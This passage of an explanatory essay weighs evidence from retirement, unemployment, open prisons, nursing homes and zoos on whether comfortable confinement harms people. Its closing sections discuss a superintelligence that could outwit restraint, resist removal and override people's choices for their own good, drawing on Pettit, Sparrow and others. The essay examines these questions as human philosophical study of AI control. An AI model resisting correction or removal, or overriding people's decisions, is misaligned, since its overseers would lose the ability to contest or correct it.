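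Depression among the men fell by an average of 23 percentage points once they passed the early retirement age, and the improvement grew as more of their peers retired. For comparison, depression is about 10 points more common among people who have lost a spouse. The men also became more likely to describe themselves as retired, although they had no retirement income. The researchers found no such improvement among employed men, disabled men or women, who either already met the expectation to work or faced a weaker one. They also tested whether more generous benefits, an approaching pension or friends with more free time could explain the result, and found no support for any of these. Wachtel reports in *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?* that the team saw a similar pattern in American data.

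The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The fall was 15 points with a broader comparison group and 12 with a simpler method. Four to five years after the early retirement age, the estimated improvement reached about 37 points. That is hard to reconcile with the same survey's finding that depression among unemployed men fell by just under 20 points between ages fifty and seventy. But even the lowest estimate is large for men whose own circumstances barely changed.

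### Why retirees are a special case

People who retire from a job and people who become unemployed differ before either group stops working, so happy retirees don't prove that idleness is harmless once the stigma is gone. Hetschko and colleagues looked at Germans who were still employed three years before retirement. Those who would soon be unemployed already rated their lives at 6.31, against 7.29 for those who would keep their jobs until they retired. That gap did not grow when the first group lost their jobs. They may have seen the layoffs coming, which could have lowered their earlier ratings. When the researchers compared the same people over longer periods, they found that unemployment lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, so most of the gap between the two groups came from something other than being out of work.

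People who retire early by choice are also a selected group, since many of them expected to enjoy it. Those who love their jobs, or who would not know what to do at home, can often put off retirement. If machines did all the work, these people would have to stop working too.

Retirees' neighbors also think they have earned their rest. Chan and colleagues cite research in which people describe retirement as a reward for having done one's share of work. Even the Germans who retired from unemployment needed at least fifteen years in the public pension system to claim an early pension on that basis, and after 1992 they also needed eight years of contributions in the ten before retirement. After retiring, they met the norm that a person should work for several decades and then may stop. Someone who had never worked could not meet it, and we can learn very little from the retirement studies about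 how such a person would feel.

Finally, retirees can change how they live. Many take part-time jobs, and those who dislike one way of spending their time can try another. They have the freedom that the wolf in the fable cared about, so their contentment doesn't show how people would feel in confinement.

### If everyone stopped working at once

If people suffer from unemployment partly because others expect them to work, they should suffer less where many others are also out of work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found, in seven rounds of a British survey, that unemployed people had higher well-being when their partner, other members of their household or more people in their region were also unemployed. The pattern was far stronger among men. Researchers have since reported similar results from Australia, South Africa and Germany, although the wider evidence on regional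 unemployment is mixed. Hetschko and colleagues describe a related study in which researchers took lower support for cutting unemployment benefits as a sign of a weaker work ethic. Unemployment lowered well-being less in regions where that support was lower.

The effect on people who still have jobs is often the reverse. Clark's working paper *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (2001) reports that the unemployment of people close to them often lowers their well-being. Chan and colleagues suggest that they may fear for their own jobs, feel guilty, or stay in a job they dislike because they could not find another. A slow or uneven loss of jobs would thus be hard on both groups, since people without work would still face the full social norm while those with work would worry.

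If everyone stopped working at once, nobody would worry about losing a job or look down on people without one. Chan and colleagues think that in such a society expectations about work could shift radically and being jobless could do less psychological harm. Another reason to expect this is that people often resent an idle neighbor because they believe the neighbor is living off their work. That complaint has no basis when machines do the work, although people may keep making it out of habit.

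But scattered unemployment is weak evidence of how people would live if everyone were idle. Marienthal is the closest thing to a direct test, and the villagers there became resigned even though their neighbours were also unemployed. Unlike pampered prisoners, though, they were hungry. Security makes a difference: Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets as well as different attitudes to work. The villagers also still lived in a country where other people had jobs, and two years may be too short for the norm of working to fade.

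In the Danish plant closures, losing a job raised workers' risk of death more where local unemployment was high, even though unemployed people tend to report better well-being in such places. Living among other unemployed people may ease shame without reducing the harms that lead to death.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments in Britain and elsewhere paid most of the wages of furloughed workers, whose employers had nothing for them to do. Millions of people therefore stopped working at the same time, with an income and without disgrace. But lockdowns also took away much of their social life, many of them feared the virus, and most expected to go back to their jobs. Any one of these reasons would make their good or bad spirits poor evidence about permanent idleness.

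The norm could also outlast the need for work, since adults who grew up believing that decent people work would probably not drop the belief as soon as work disappeared. Their grandchildren might never acquire it, and would then avoid the shame that hurts unemployed men today. They might still lack whatever the Rohingya workers gained from being useful to their families. All the studies of the norm come from societies that still expected adults to work, so they can't show how much of the harm of unemployment would remain if the norm disappeared.

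### How little activity may be enough

Retirees are rarely completely idle, since they mind grandchildren, run clubs and sit on committees. How much useful activity people need matters in practice, because a few hours a week would be much easier to preserve than full-time jobs.

A small amount of volunteering seems to be enough. Chan and colleagues report that older adults begin to benefit at one hour a week and gain little more beyond two hours. Volunteers who do several kinds of work, and those who feel appreciated, benefit more. Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, so some of this benefit may not come from volunteering. Caring for relatives is less consistently linked to well-being. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who are their grandchildren's main caregivers are under more strain, especially the grandfathers.

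The best evidence on paid work comes from Britain. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used eight rounds of a household survey covering almost 85,000 people below retirement age. It followed the same people as they moved in and out of work and changed their hours, adjusting for changes in health, household income and family life. It left out retired people and full-time students. The table shows how much better people did in a job than when unemployed. Mental health is scored from 0 to 36 and life satisfaction from 1 to 7.

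| Weekly hours | Mental health, men | Mental health, women | Life satisfaction, men | Life satisfaction, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.06, possibly chance |
| Over 20, up to 24 | 0.91, possibly chance | 1.05 | 0.25, possibly chance | 0.13 |
| Over 36, up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.05, possibly chance |

A job of one day a week or less gave men about three-fifths of the improvement in mental health that a full-time job gave them, and women about four-fifths. Among people with jobs, Kamerāde and colleagues found no number of hours that was clearly best. But women's life satisfaction barely responded to any amount of work, and men who had been outside the labor force, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours. If machines take most of the work, the researchers suggest sharing out the rest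 so that everyone has a short working week.

This encouraging result agrees with the experiment in the Rohingya camps, where the counting job took only about seven and a half hours a week. But the British survey cannot show why eight hours helped. People may need only a little structure and usefulness, or even a tiny job may let them say "I work" and so satisfy the norm that people should work. If the second explanation is right, a tiny job would be neither helpful nor necessary in a society that had stopped caring who worked.

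Hobbies are a useful comparison because they don't satisfy the norm to work and usually nobody depends on them. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people who have hobbies, go to clubs or cook for pleasure are less depressed. Depression also makes people give up hobbies, so the studies may overstate the benefit. But if some of the benefit is real, people can gain from activities that nobody needs, and a pampered prisoner could do those.

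### Losing mental sharpness

Satisfied retirees may still be losing cognitive ability, which satisfaction surveys do not measure. The economists Rohwedder and Willis, whose work Chan and colleagues describe, compared countries with different retirement policies to separate the effect of retiring from the effect of aging. They found that early retirement caused a significant drop in cognitive ability. Countries that encourage early retirement may differ in other ways that affect test scores, but later studies within the United States and Britain also found that retirement speeds up cognitive decline. The effect is larger for men than for women.

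The usual explanation, known as "use it or lose it", is that a job makes people remember, plan and solve problems, and many stop when they no longer have to. Volunteering and involvement in the arts are associated with better cognitive health in later life, which suggests that other demanding activities might replace work. But people would have to choose these activities themselves, and few of the men of Marienthal did.

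This is the clearest harm in the retirement research that neither a secure income nor a change in social norms would obviously prevent. It also affects people who chose to stop working and are glad they did. The studies measured it in people who had used their minds at work for decades, so they can't show whether people who have never had a job would lose the same abilities earlier or never develop some of them.

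## Confinement and lack of control in comfortable places

Retired people are free to change how they live, and the Rohingya refugees were desperately poor as well as confined, so neither group can show how confinement affects comfortable people. Better evidence would come from people who are safe, well fed and decently treated but cannot leave. Prisoners in Norway's mildest prisons and old people in nursing homes come fairly close. Zoo animals are a popular but more distant comparison.

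### An island with few locked doors

About a third of Norway's prison places are in open prisons, which have light security and let prisoners move around by day. The best known is Bastøy, an island prison for about 115 men. The sociologist Victor Shammas visited it over three months in 2011, interviewed fifteen prisoners and had dozens of other conversations with prisoners and staff.

*A prison without walls* (Shammas, 2015) describes a prison that hardly looks like one. Most of the men lived in small wooden houses, four to six to a house, and walked or cycled to work or classes. They earned about 300 kroner (£28) a week, enough for snacks, tobacco and phone credit. Many Norwegian prisoners get eighteen days of home leave a year, and those with children usually get thirty. A few trusted men worked on the ferry to the mainland.

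Most prisoners could have escaped the island without much effort, and one did, in a stolen canoe. But a man on the run cannot easily rent a flat or take a job, so escape offered no real exit. One prisoner told Shammas that anyone could run away, "But then you'll never get it over with."

Some of the prisoners valued their work highly. One man who looked after the prison's five horses cared mainly that they had food and water and were treated properly, and not much about riding them or using them to collect garbage. At a meeting between staff and former prisoners, another man who had looked after the horses said that Bastøy was the first place where anyone had taken him seriously, and that his work there had mattered to someone. These men were confined but not idle, and they seem to have gained much the same thing as the Rohingya who counted their neighbors.

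Life on the island was still painful. The men had to line up for a head count three times a day, give urine samples on demand and stay indoors after eleven at night. In the shared houses they depended on the good behavior of housemates, whose loud music or smoking could get everyone into trouble. They could see the lighted homes of ordinary people across the water, and some found the view bittersweet. They also feared "getting sent", their phrase for a forced transfer to a closed prison. In 2011 the prison sent back 29 men, about a fifth of those who passed through that year. One of them had put a sock over a smoke detector so he could smoke in his room. His friend Mario, who used a plastic bag instead, told Shammas that if he had been transferred, he would have lost his place in a halfway house, his new job and perhaps his wife.

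Shammas calls such hardships "pains of freedom", also the title of his earlier article on the same fieldwork. Prisoners with some liberty must constantly judge how much of it they may use, and with so few guards, they have to do much of the guarding themselves. They are also close enough to ordinary life to be reminded of what they are missing.

Much of this would disappear if the keeper did not want to punish anyone. The head counts and drug tests exist because the men are convicts, and the men fear a transfer only because they could be sent somewhere worse. Most of them had also already served at least half their sentence in a closed prison, which probably made them more grateful for Bastøy than people who had never lived anywhere harsher would be.

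### Boredom behind the walls

*Contrasts in freedom* (Mjåland, Laursen and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample than the fifteen men on one island, surveying 1,082 prisoners in thirteen prisons in Norway and in England and Wales. In both countries, people in open prisons rated their experience clearly better than people in closed ones did. They suffered from much the same problems, but less severely, and found them easier to manage.

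In a 2024 review for Jotwell, the criminologist Elena Larrauri lists the five main problems that Norwegian prisoners named in both kinds of prison. They missed somebody, missed having a social life, felt they had let down their family or friends, thought their sentence was unfairly long, and felt their life was being wasted. A pampered prisoner would have company and no sentence, and so would have none of these problems except, perhaps, the feeling of a wasted life. But an idle person who is free to leave can feel that too, so it isn't clearly a harm of confinement.

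Closed prisons are also notoriously dull. Shammas quotes the legal scholar Franklin Zimring as saying, "The leading public health problem in prison is boredom." This is a remark, not a measurement, but it agrees with what the men on Bastøy said about the closed prisons they had come from. They spoke of "sentencing injuries", in which years without decisions to make had weakened their will and they had come to dread crowds and traffic. Some had got used to eating dinner at two in the afternoon.

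An open prison gives people both more to do and more freedom, so we can't tell from the survey which makes prison easier to bear. The authorities may also send people there who would cope well anywhere. This is a serious problem in England and Wales, where prisoners must first pass a risk assessment, and a smaller one in Norway, where many people with short sentences go straight to an open prison. Light security alone may not achieve much. Researchers who studied English open prisons in the 1970s were surprised by how closely the prisons resembled closed ones.

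Conditions on Bastøy have since worsened. Nyvoll (2025), in *‘Exceptional’ Open Prisons Under Pressure*, interviewed 51 prisoners there and at Leira, a smaller open prison, during budget cuts and Covid restrictions. Both prisons had cut activities and tightened their rules. The men on Bastøy also saw less of the staff and trusted them less. Because activity and freedom again declined together, the study doesn't help to separate their effects. It does show that the comforts of a gentle prison can shrink for reasons unrelated to the prisoners' behaviour.

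### A plant and a film night

Nursing homes are a better test in one respect, because nobody is there as a punishment. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that many residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that the damage might be reversible. They tried to reverse it in 91 residents on two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut.

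The home's administrator told the 47 people on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and how to spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to see a film. She told the 44 people on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. They also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which night they would see the film. Both floors therefore had the same comforts and, in principle, differed only in how much control the residents had.

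After three weeks, nurses judged that 93 percent of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall, while 71 percent of those on the second floor had become more debilitated. When Rodin and Langer returned eighteen months after the experiment, seven of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died (15 percent), compared with thirteen of the 44 on the second (30 percent). Since then, psychology textbooks have included the story that looking after a plant can halve an old person's risk of dying.

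The finding about deaths is much less secure than its fame suggests. In 1978 the journal published a correction because Rodin and Langer had made a mistake in testing whether the difference in deaths could be due to chance. With the right calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large a little under one time in ten, which is too often for most researchers to count it as a finding. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers randomly assigned whole floors to the two treatments, not individual residents, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. With only one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or a bout of flu on one of them could have produced the whole result. The database also records usable data for only 45 people and a non-response rate of 51 percent.

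The psychologist James Coyne has attacked both the experiment and the way Langer still presents it, as the trade publication McKnight's reports in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* He complains, among other things, that the experiment was a product of its time. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports a later and much smaller experiment, in which residents who were encouraged to make choices scored higher afterward on self-esteem and perceived competence than a control group of fourteen, who heard a message about the home's commitment to caring for them. That finding is believable, but it concerns only what residents thought of themselves, not their risk of death.

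In 1976, Richard Schulz tested the effect of control by arranging for students to visit residents of a retirement home over two months. He divided forty residents into four groups of ten. The first group decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last. The second had no say but knew when the student was coming, the third got visits without warning, and the fourth got none. The first two groups both ended up healthier, more active and more hopeful than the other two. Having something to look forward to may therefore have helped residents more than being in charge.

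Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the visits stopped, and in 1978 they reported that the benefits had vanished. The residents who had gained from the visits had declined steeply, while the others had stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa thought that Langer and Rodin's residents had kept their gains because the administrator had told them they could run their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had controlled only the visits, which had ended.

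With ten people in a group, a few illnesses can sharply lower the average, and these residents lost a visitor as well as a choice. But if the result is real, taking control away from people harms them more than never giving it to them. The first generation to live under the care of machines would suffer more than their descendants, who would have had less control to lose.

All of these experiments concerned small choices, such as when to see a film or a visitor. Any sensible keeper would leave such choices to people, and could easily do so. Nobody in Hamden offered the residents a vote on how to run the home or a way to live well outside it. The care-home research is a good reason to let people arrange their own days, but it can't show how people would fare if they had complete control over their days and none over their society.

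### Long lives in zoos

Zoo animals get food, shelter, veterinary care and protection from predators, and they generally live longer as a result. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. It defined longevity as the age by which 90 percent of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, zoo animals lived longer in 84 percent of the species.

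Short-lived species that breed fast gained the most, because so many of them starve or get eaten in the wild. Species that mature late and breed slowly gained little, and a few lost some years. Humans belong among the slow species, but that doesn't mean captivity would shorten our lives. Slow species gain little from a zoo because few of their adults die young in the wild anyway, and the records for them mostly reflect how zoos kept animals decades ago. Tidière and colleagues also warn against treating their survival figures as an ethical verdict, noting that nobody knows whether animals born in a zoo experience the enclosure as a limit on their choices or as a safe place where they can relax.

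Elephants used to be the main exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared females in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and in the Burmese timber industry.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths counted | 35.9 |
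| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by people | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in captivity, Burmese timber industry | 41.7 |

The Burmese elephants were also captive and had to haul logs, yet they lived more than twice as long as zoo elephants, which had no work to do. This doesn't show that work kept them healthy, because they also lived in their native climate, and timber elephants traditionally feed in the forest at night with other elephants. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress or obesity was killing the zoo elephants. Asian elephants born in zoos also died younger than those imported at about three years old from the wild. Being born in captivity evidently did not make it healthier for them, and the harm seems to have begun before birth or in early infancy.

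Zoos have since become better at keeping elephants. Researchers led by the Zoological Society of London examined the records of more than 3,000 zoo elephants and compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21 percent for females and up to 44 percent for males, according to *ZIMS in Research* by Species360, which runs the database the researchers used. Zoo elephants now survive about as well as, or better than, the Kenyan and Burmese elephants they were compared with. The campaign group Born Free replies, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, that average life expectancies of 30 to 40 years are far below the ages wild elephants can reach, but this unfairly compares an average with a maximum.

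How captivity compares with freedom depends on how safe the free animals are. In Amboseli, free elephants have a median lifespan of about 36 years if people might kill them and 56 if they are safe from people. Zoo elephants with a median lifespan of 36 years would therefore live as long as free elephants in danger, but about 20 years less than safe ones. A comparison between pampered prisoners and free people likewise depends on whether the free people are safe.

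King penguins in zoos live longer than wild ones but seem to age faster. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a median lifespan of about 21 years in zoos, against 13.5 in the wild. The researchers also took blood from 64 males and estimated each bird's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA that change as an animal grows older. Zoo birds were biologically between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age. The researchers think that plentiful food and little exercise make the birds age faster, while protection keeps them alive at an age when a frail bird would die at sea. All the sampled birds were still alive, so nobody yet knows whether the ones that looked older will die sooner. If the researchers are right, the damage comes from an inactive life, and a person could avoid it by exercising.

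### Pacing, and working for food

Many captive animals pace the same route for hours, sway from side to side or pull out their own feathers. Zoologists call repetitive behavior with no obvious purpose a stereotypy, and they usually treat it as a sign that something is or was wrong. Species prone to it can still live longer in captivity, so lifespan alone doesn't show how well captivity suits an animal. Carnivores are especially prone to stereotypies, yet every carnivore species in Tidière and colleagues' sample lived longer in zoos than in the wild. Polar bears are notorious pacers, but *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that females of four species, including polar bears, now live between 1.65 and 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild.

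In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared carnivore species and found that the best predictor of how much a species paced in captivity was how far it ranges in the wild. Polar bears and lions, which cover huge areas, did badly, and species with small territories coped better. But a wild bear that travels a long way also makes many decisions and meets new things, and a small enclosure deprives it of all of these together, so the comparison is not direct evidence that confinement itself hurts. *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity*, a critical review, lists autonomy, choice and mental challenge alongside space and company among the needs that zoos struggle to meet. Stereotypies such as pacing are also an unreliable guide to how an animal feels now, because the habit may persist long after keepers have improved the animal's conditions.

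Idleness seems to bother animals too. In the 1960s, a researcher named Jensen noticed that rats would press a lever for food even when identical food was free in a dish nearby. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists other animals that do this, including pigs, chickens, starlings, giraffes, chimpanzees and several kinds of parrot. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, captive maned wolves got half their diet by searching for food scattered through the vegetation, although they could have eaten entirely from a tray. Grizzly bears sometimes broke open ice blocks and boxes to get food, but they also ate free food.

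Pets are less inclined to work for food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that cats prefer free food to food they have to work for. Pet dogs will work for food when free food is available, but they show no preference for doing so (*Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*). Domestication alone doesn't seem to explain this, because pigs, goats and cattle contrafreeload.

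Biologists have two main explanations for contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food they could get freely, and both could be true. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes the idea that animals work to gather information. In nature a food source may fail, so it helps to learn about others while there is still plenty to eat. This would explain why hungry animals contrafreeload less, since they need the food more than the information. The other idea is that animals like to have an effect on their surroundings, so they find it rewarding to do a task successfully. No one has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals, as we would expect if it makes up for something that captivity lacks.

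On either explanation, animals can benefit from activity they don't need for survival, much as older people seem to benefit from hobbies. But a maned wolf presumably doesn't wonder whether its search has a point, whereas a person would know that the keeper had hidden the food, just as the builders of Hsee's useless bridges might find out that nobody needed them. We therefore can't tell from contrafreeloading whether people also need somebody to depend on what they do.

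### The mice that stopped breeding

People who think comfort ruins a society often cite an experiment by John Calhoun, an American who studied animal behavior. In 1968 he put eight mice into a pen about two and a half meters square, with unlimited food and water, nesting boxes for thousands, and no predators. The colony, which he called Universe 25, grew to about 2,200 mice. Then mothers began to neglect or attack their young, some males fought constantly, and others withdrew and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. After about day 600 no young survived, and the colony eventually died out.

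Calhoun's Universe 25 differed from ordinary mouse colonies in being crowded and closed. Young mice that found no place in the group would normally have moved away, but in the pen they had to stay among hundreds of others. Calhoun blamed the colony's collapse on too many unwanted encounters and too few social roles, and he meant the experiment as a warning about crowding. The experiment does not support the popular retelling, in which the mice died because they had everything they needed and nothing to strive for. Millions of laboratory and pet mice have free food and nothing to do, and they breed well, so plenty and idleness cannot be enough to stop a colony from reproducing.

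Calhoun's mouse colony is at most weak evidence about how having no exit would affect a pampered prisoner. He reported on only one colony and had no comparison group with a way out. Also, mice, unlike people, can't agree on new rules when the old ones stop working.

### Whether liberty matters for its own sake

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks confinement harms people in a different way than it harms most animals. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009), he says that a creature has an interest in something if it makes life go better for the creature itself. Liberty can do this instrumentally, by helping the creature avoid suffering or get what it wants, or intrinsically, by being good for it regardless of its other effects. Cochrane argues that most animals have only an instrumental interest in liberty, but that most adult humans have an intrinsic one.

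Cochrane supports the claim about humans with two examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman seems to have good friends and a loving wife, but they are actors, and he does not know that his life is a television program. Most people think that this is a bad life for him, even though he enjoys it and the truth might make him unhappy, so liberty must be worth more to him than the pleasure it brings. The other example is a slave whose upbringing has taught her that she matters less than her master, and who wants above all to serve him. She gets what she wants, yet most people think that she would be better off free, so the value of liberty can't lie only in satisfying desires.

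According to Cochrane, Truman and the slave have lost the chance to use their autonomy, meaning the ability to form, revise and live by a view of what makes a good life. He sees no sign that most animals have this ability. Fish, rats and cats act on their desires, but nothing in their behavior suggests that they consider whether those desires are worth having. A well-treated horse bred and trained for show jumping loses nothing by not choosing its career, but raising a child in the same way to be a gymnast would harm the child. Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions, and Cochrane thinks that states should, as a precaution, ban keeping them.

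Other philosophers have tried to give animals a stronger claim to freedom. Tom Regan argued that animals are autonomous in a weaker sense, because they have preferences and can act to satisfy them. Cochrane answers that a dog with a kind owner can pursue food, exercise and company without being free, whereas a slave with a kind master still cannot choose her own way of life. Paul Taylor and Martha Nussbaum held, in different ways, that it is good for an animal to live as its kind naturally lives. Cochrane replies that an animal can be a fine specimen without having a good life. A stag behaves naturally when he fights over territory, but the fight is not good for him if he loses and is badly wounded.

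*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* argues, against Cochrane, that any creature that can act has an interest in living without interference, or outside another's power, whether or not it can reflect on its desires. *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, also critical of Cochrane, argues that public concern about animal pain already commits people to valuing animals' liberty for its own sake. These disputes matter greatly for zoos but less for people, because both sides accept that humans have this interest in liberty.

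Cochrane's human examples are weaker than they look because each contains a second wrong. Everyone Truman loves is lying to him, and the slave has been raised to despise herself. Suppose Truman knew about the program, his friends and wife were real, and the only wrong was that he could never leave the town. Most people would probably still say he had lost something important, but they might disagree about how much. If he longed to see the world, as he does in the film, he would have lost a great deal, but apparently very little if he loved the town and never wanted to leave.

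A man who loves the town he can't leave has still lost something on Cochrane's account, because autonomy includes the ability to revise one's idea of a good life. If he loves the town at thirty but is sick of it by fifty, he will need a way out. So even people who are truly content have a reason to want an exit. This reason hardly applies to a dog, whose idea of a good life is unlikely to change. Cochrane also allows that autonomous people may choose to hand over authority over parts of their lives, so people who accept a keeper are not necessarily worse off. But they would give up more if they could never dismiss the keeper.

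If Cochrane is right, the comparison with pets is misleading. People born under the care of machines would be brought up like pets, but unlike pets they could think about how they wanted to live and change their minds. On Cochrane's account, the interest in liberty depends only on having that ability, so it would not matter how much cleverer the keeper was. A contented spaniel is therefore poor evidence that people would live well under a kind keeper. A pacing polar bear is also poor evidence that they would live badly, because the bear probably suffers from a lack of space and occupation, and a keeper could provide both for people.

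No study has yet found that adults who have useful work, their families around them and control over their own days feel worse just because they cannot leave. The men on Bastøy come closest to this, but much of what hurt them came from being convicts. The case against comfortable confinement therefore depends less on how people feel than on the argument that they lose something even when they feel fine.

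## Living at the mercy of a benevolent keeper

Cochrane thought even contented people lose something if they can never revise how they live. A kind keeper might let them revise nearly everything, which makes it harder to say what they have lost. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which began in ancient Rome, answer that these people are unfree because the keeper could stop them whenever it liked. The Romans likewise thought a slave with an easygoing master was still a slave.

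Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone else to turn this idea into a modern theory. In his book *Republicanism* (1997) he set three conditions for one party to dominate another:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The power extends to choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as taking away an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading someone about it. A power is arbitrary if it is unchecked, even if its holder uses it fairly. The choices that matter most, which he calls the basic liberties, include saying what one thinks, moving house and associating with others. People have enough protection for these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

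Isaiah Berlin's better-known theory holds that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two cases that challenge it. Under the theory, a slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so avoids punishment, would become freer as his insight improved. A colony that a distant empire mostly ignored would become less free by winning independence if its own elected government then passed more laws. Most people would agree that the slave's insight makes him better off, but few would say it makes him freer.

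In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares his theory with Berlin's and with Thomas Hobbes's older one. The table applies all three to people in comfortable confinement.

| Theory | A choice is unfree if | Prisoner who has come to like his cell | Person whose keeper could lock the door but never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something blocks the option the person prefers | Free, because he prefers to stay and nothing stops him | Free |
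| Berlin | Someone interferes with any of the options | Unfree | Free |
| Pettit | Someone else has control over any of the options | Unfree | Unfree |

Berlin rejected the Hobbesian view because it implies that prisoners could free themselves by learning to love prison. He compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit thinks Berlin should also have required that no doorkeeper be able to close any of them at will.

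A keeper can control people without interfering in their lives. *Digital Domination*, a 2025 paper on republican liberty and AI, points out that a slave who expects his master to interfere will do what the master wants without being told. A long period without interference may therefore show only that people have learned what the keeper likes.

### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

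In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. He started from Minsky's remark about pets. Sparrow argued that ensuring such an AI cared about people would not be enough, though many researchers hoped this would make it safe.

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in their important choices.
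2. A superintelligence would have that power, because it could outwit any attempt to restrain it.
3. Benevolence would change how it used the power, but would not take the power away.
4. So people would be unfree, however well the superintelligence treated them.

Anyone who worries about making a superintelligence friendly already accepts something like the second step, because friendliness would matter much less if people could easily restrain a hostile AI.

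Sparrow argued that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, in reply to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only for people's good. On Pettit's account, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that resisted removal.

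Sparrow concluded that people have strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence, but he allowed that in some circumstances they might be right to accept life as its pets. He therefore identified a drawback of living under a kind keeper without showing that the drawback outweighs every benefit.

Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad, and compares it to being dominated by God. The comparison is awkward for republicans because an almighty God could interfere in any choice and nobody could vote him out, so on Pettit's definition his existence would make everyone unfree. Many believers would be surprised by the implication that they should hope God does not exist. They might answer that a perfectly good God could not want to wrong them, which raises the question of whether engineers could build an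 AI that could not want to wrong people either.

### An AI that could not want to harm us

Republican theorists do not usually count good character as a check on power, because a kind master can change his mind. But *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) notes that Pettit has made one exception, for disabling internal barriers such as phobias. Someone with a paralyzing fear of heights has no real power to push you off a roof, even if the law allows it.

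An AI incapable of wanting to harm people might qualify. Sparrow accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would be a genuine agent. He also feared that fixing an AI's motives would make any mistakes in them permanent.

A bigger problem is that an AI that is unable to want to harm people can still interfere with them constantly. The robots in Williamson's story took away the kitchen knives because they wanted to protect people. To leave people free in Pettit's sense, an AI would have to be unable to want to override their decisions, including their bad ones.

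That suggests a different design, in which people decide what should happen and the AI only carries it out. In Pettit's example of this kind of power, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

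Sparrow also saw some merit in this proposal, and he did not object to AI as a tool. He worried about what would happen if the AI stopped taking instructions. Andrea could break open the cupboard or buy another bottle, but people might have no way to enforce a decision against a superintelligence. According to Simpson, Bob would dominate Andrea if he kept to the arrangement only out of goodwill. An obedient superintelligence would therefore leave people free only if something other than its willingness made it obey.

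### Whether the odds of interference are what matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend versions of Berlin's approach, doubt that domination is an evil separate from interference. They think power threatens freedom because its holder will probably use it, so talk of domination is an indirect way of describing how secure people are against interference. On their view, people whose keeper would almost certainly never interfere would be almost completely free.

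They can also explain what is wrong with having to please a master. A slave who will be beaten for speaking his mind cannot both speak and stay unhurt, so he is less free overall even if he always keeps quiet. Their theory can therefore account for much of what *Digital Domination* describes.

Republicans reply, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the aim is not to make the master a better person "but to render him less of a master." This states the disagreement fairly but is unlikely to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with a master who is certain to behave well.

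In practice the two theories may recommend much the same caution about AI, because small risks add up. If a benevolent keeper had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning against people, through a fault or a change in its goals, the chance would be about 10 percent over a century and about 63 percent over a thousand years. People can accept such odds if they can correct or replace the keeper after it goes wrong. Otherwise, even someone who cares only about probabilities should want a much safer keeper than any engineer could easily vouch for.

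### Whether anyone is free of such power today

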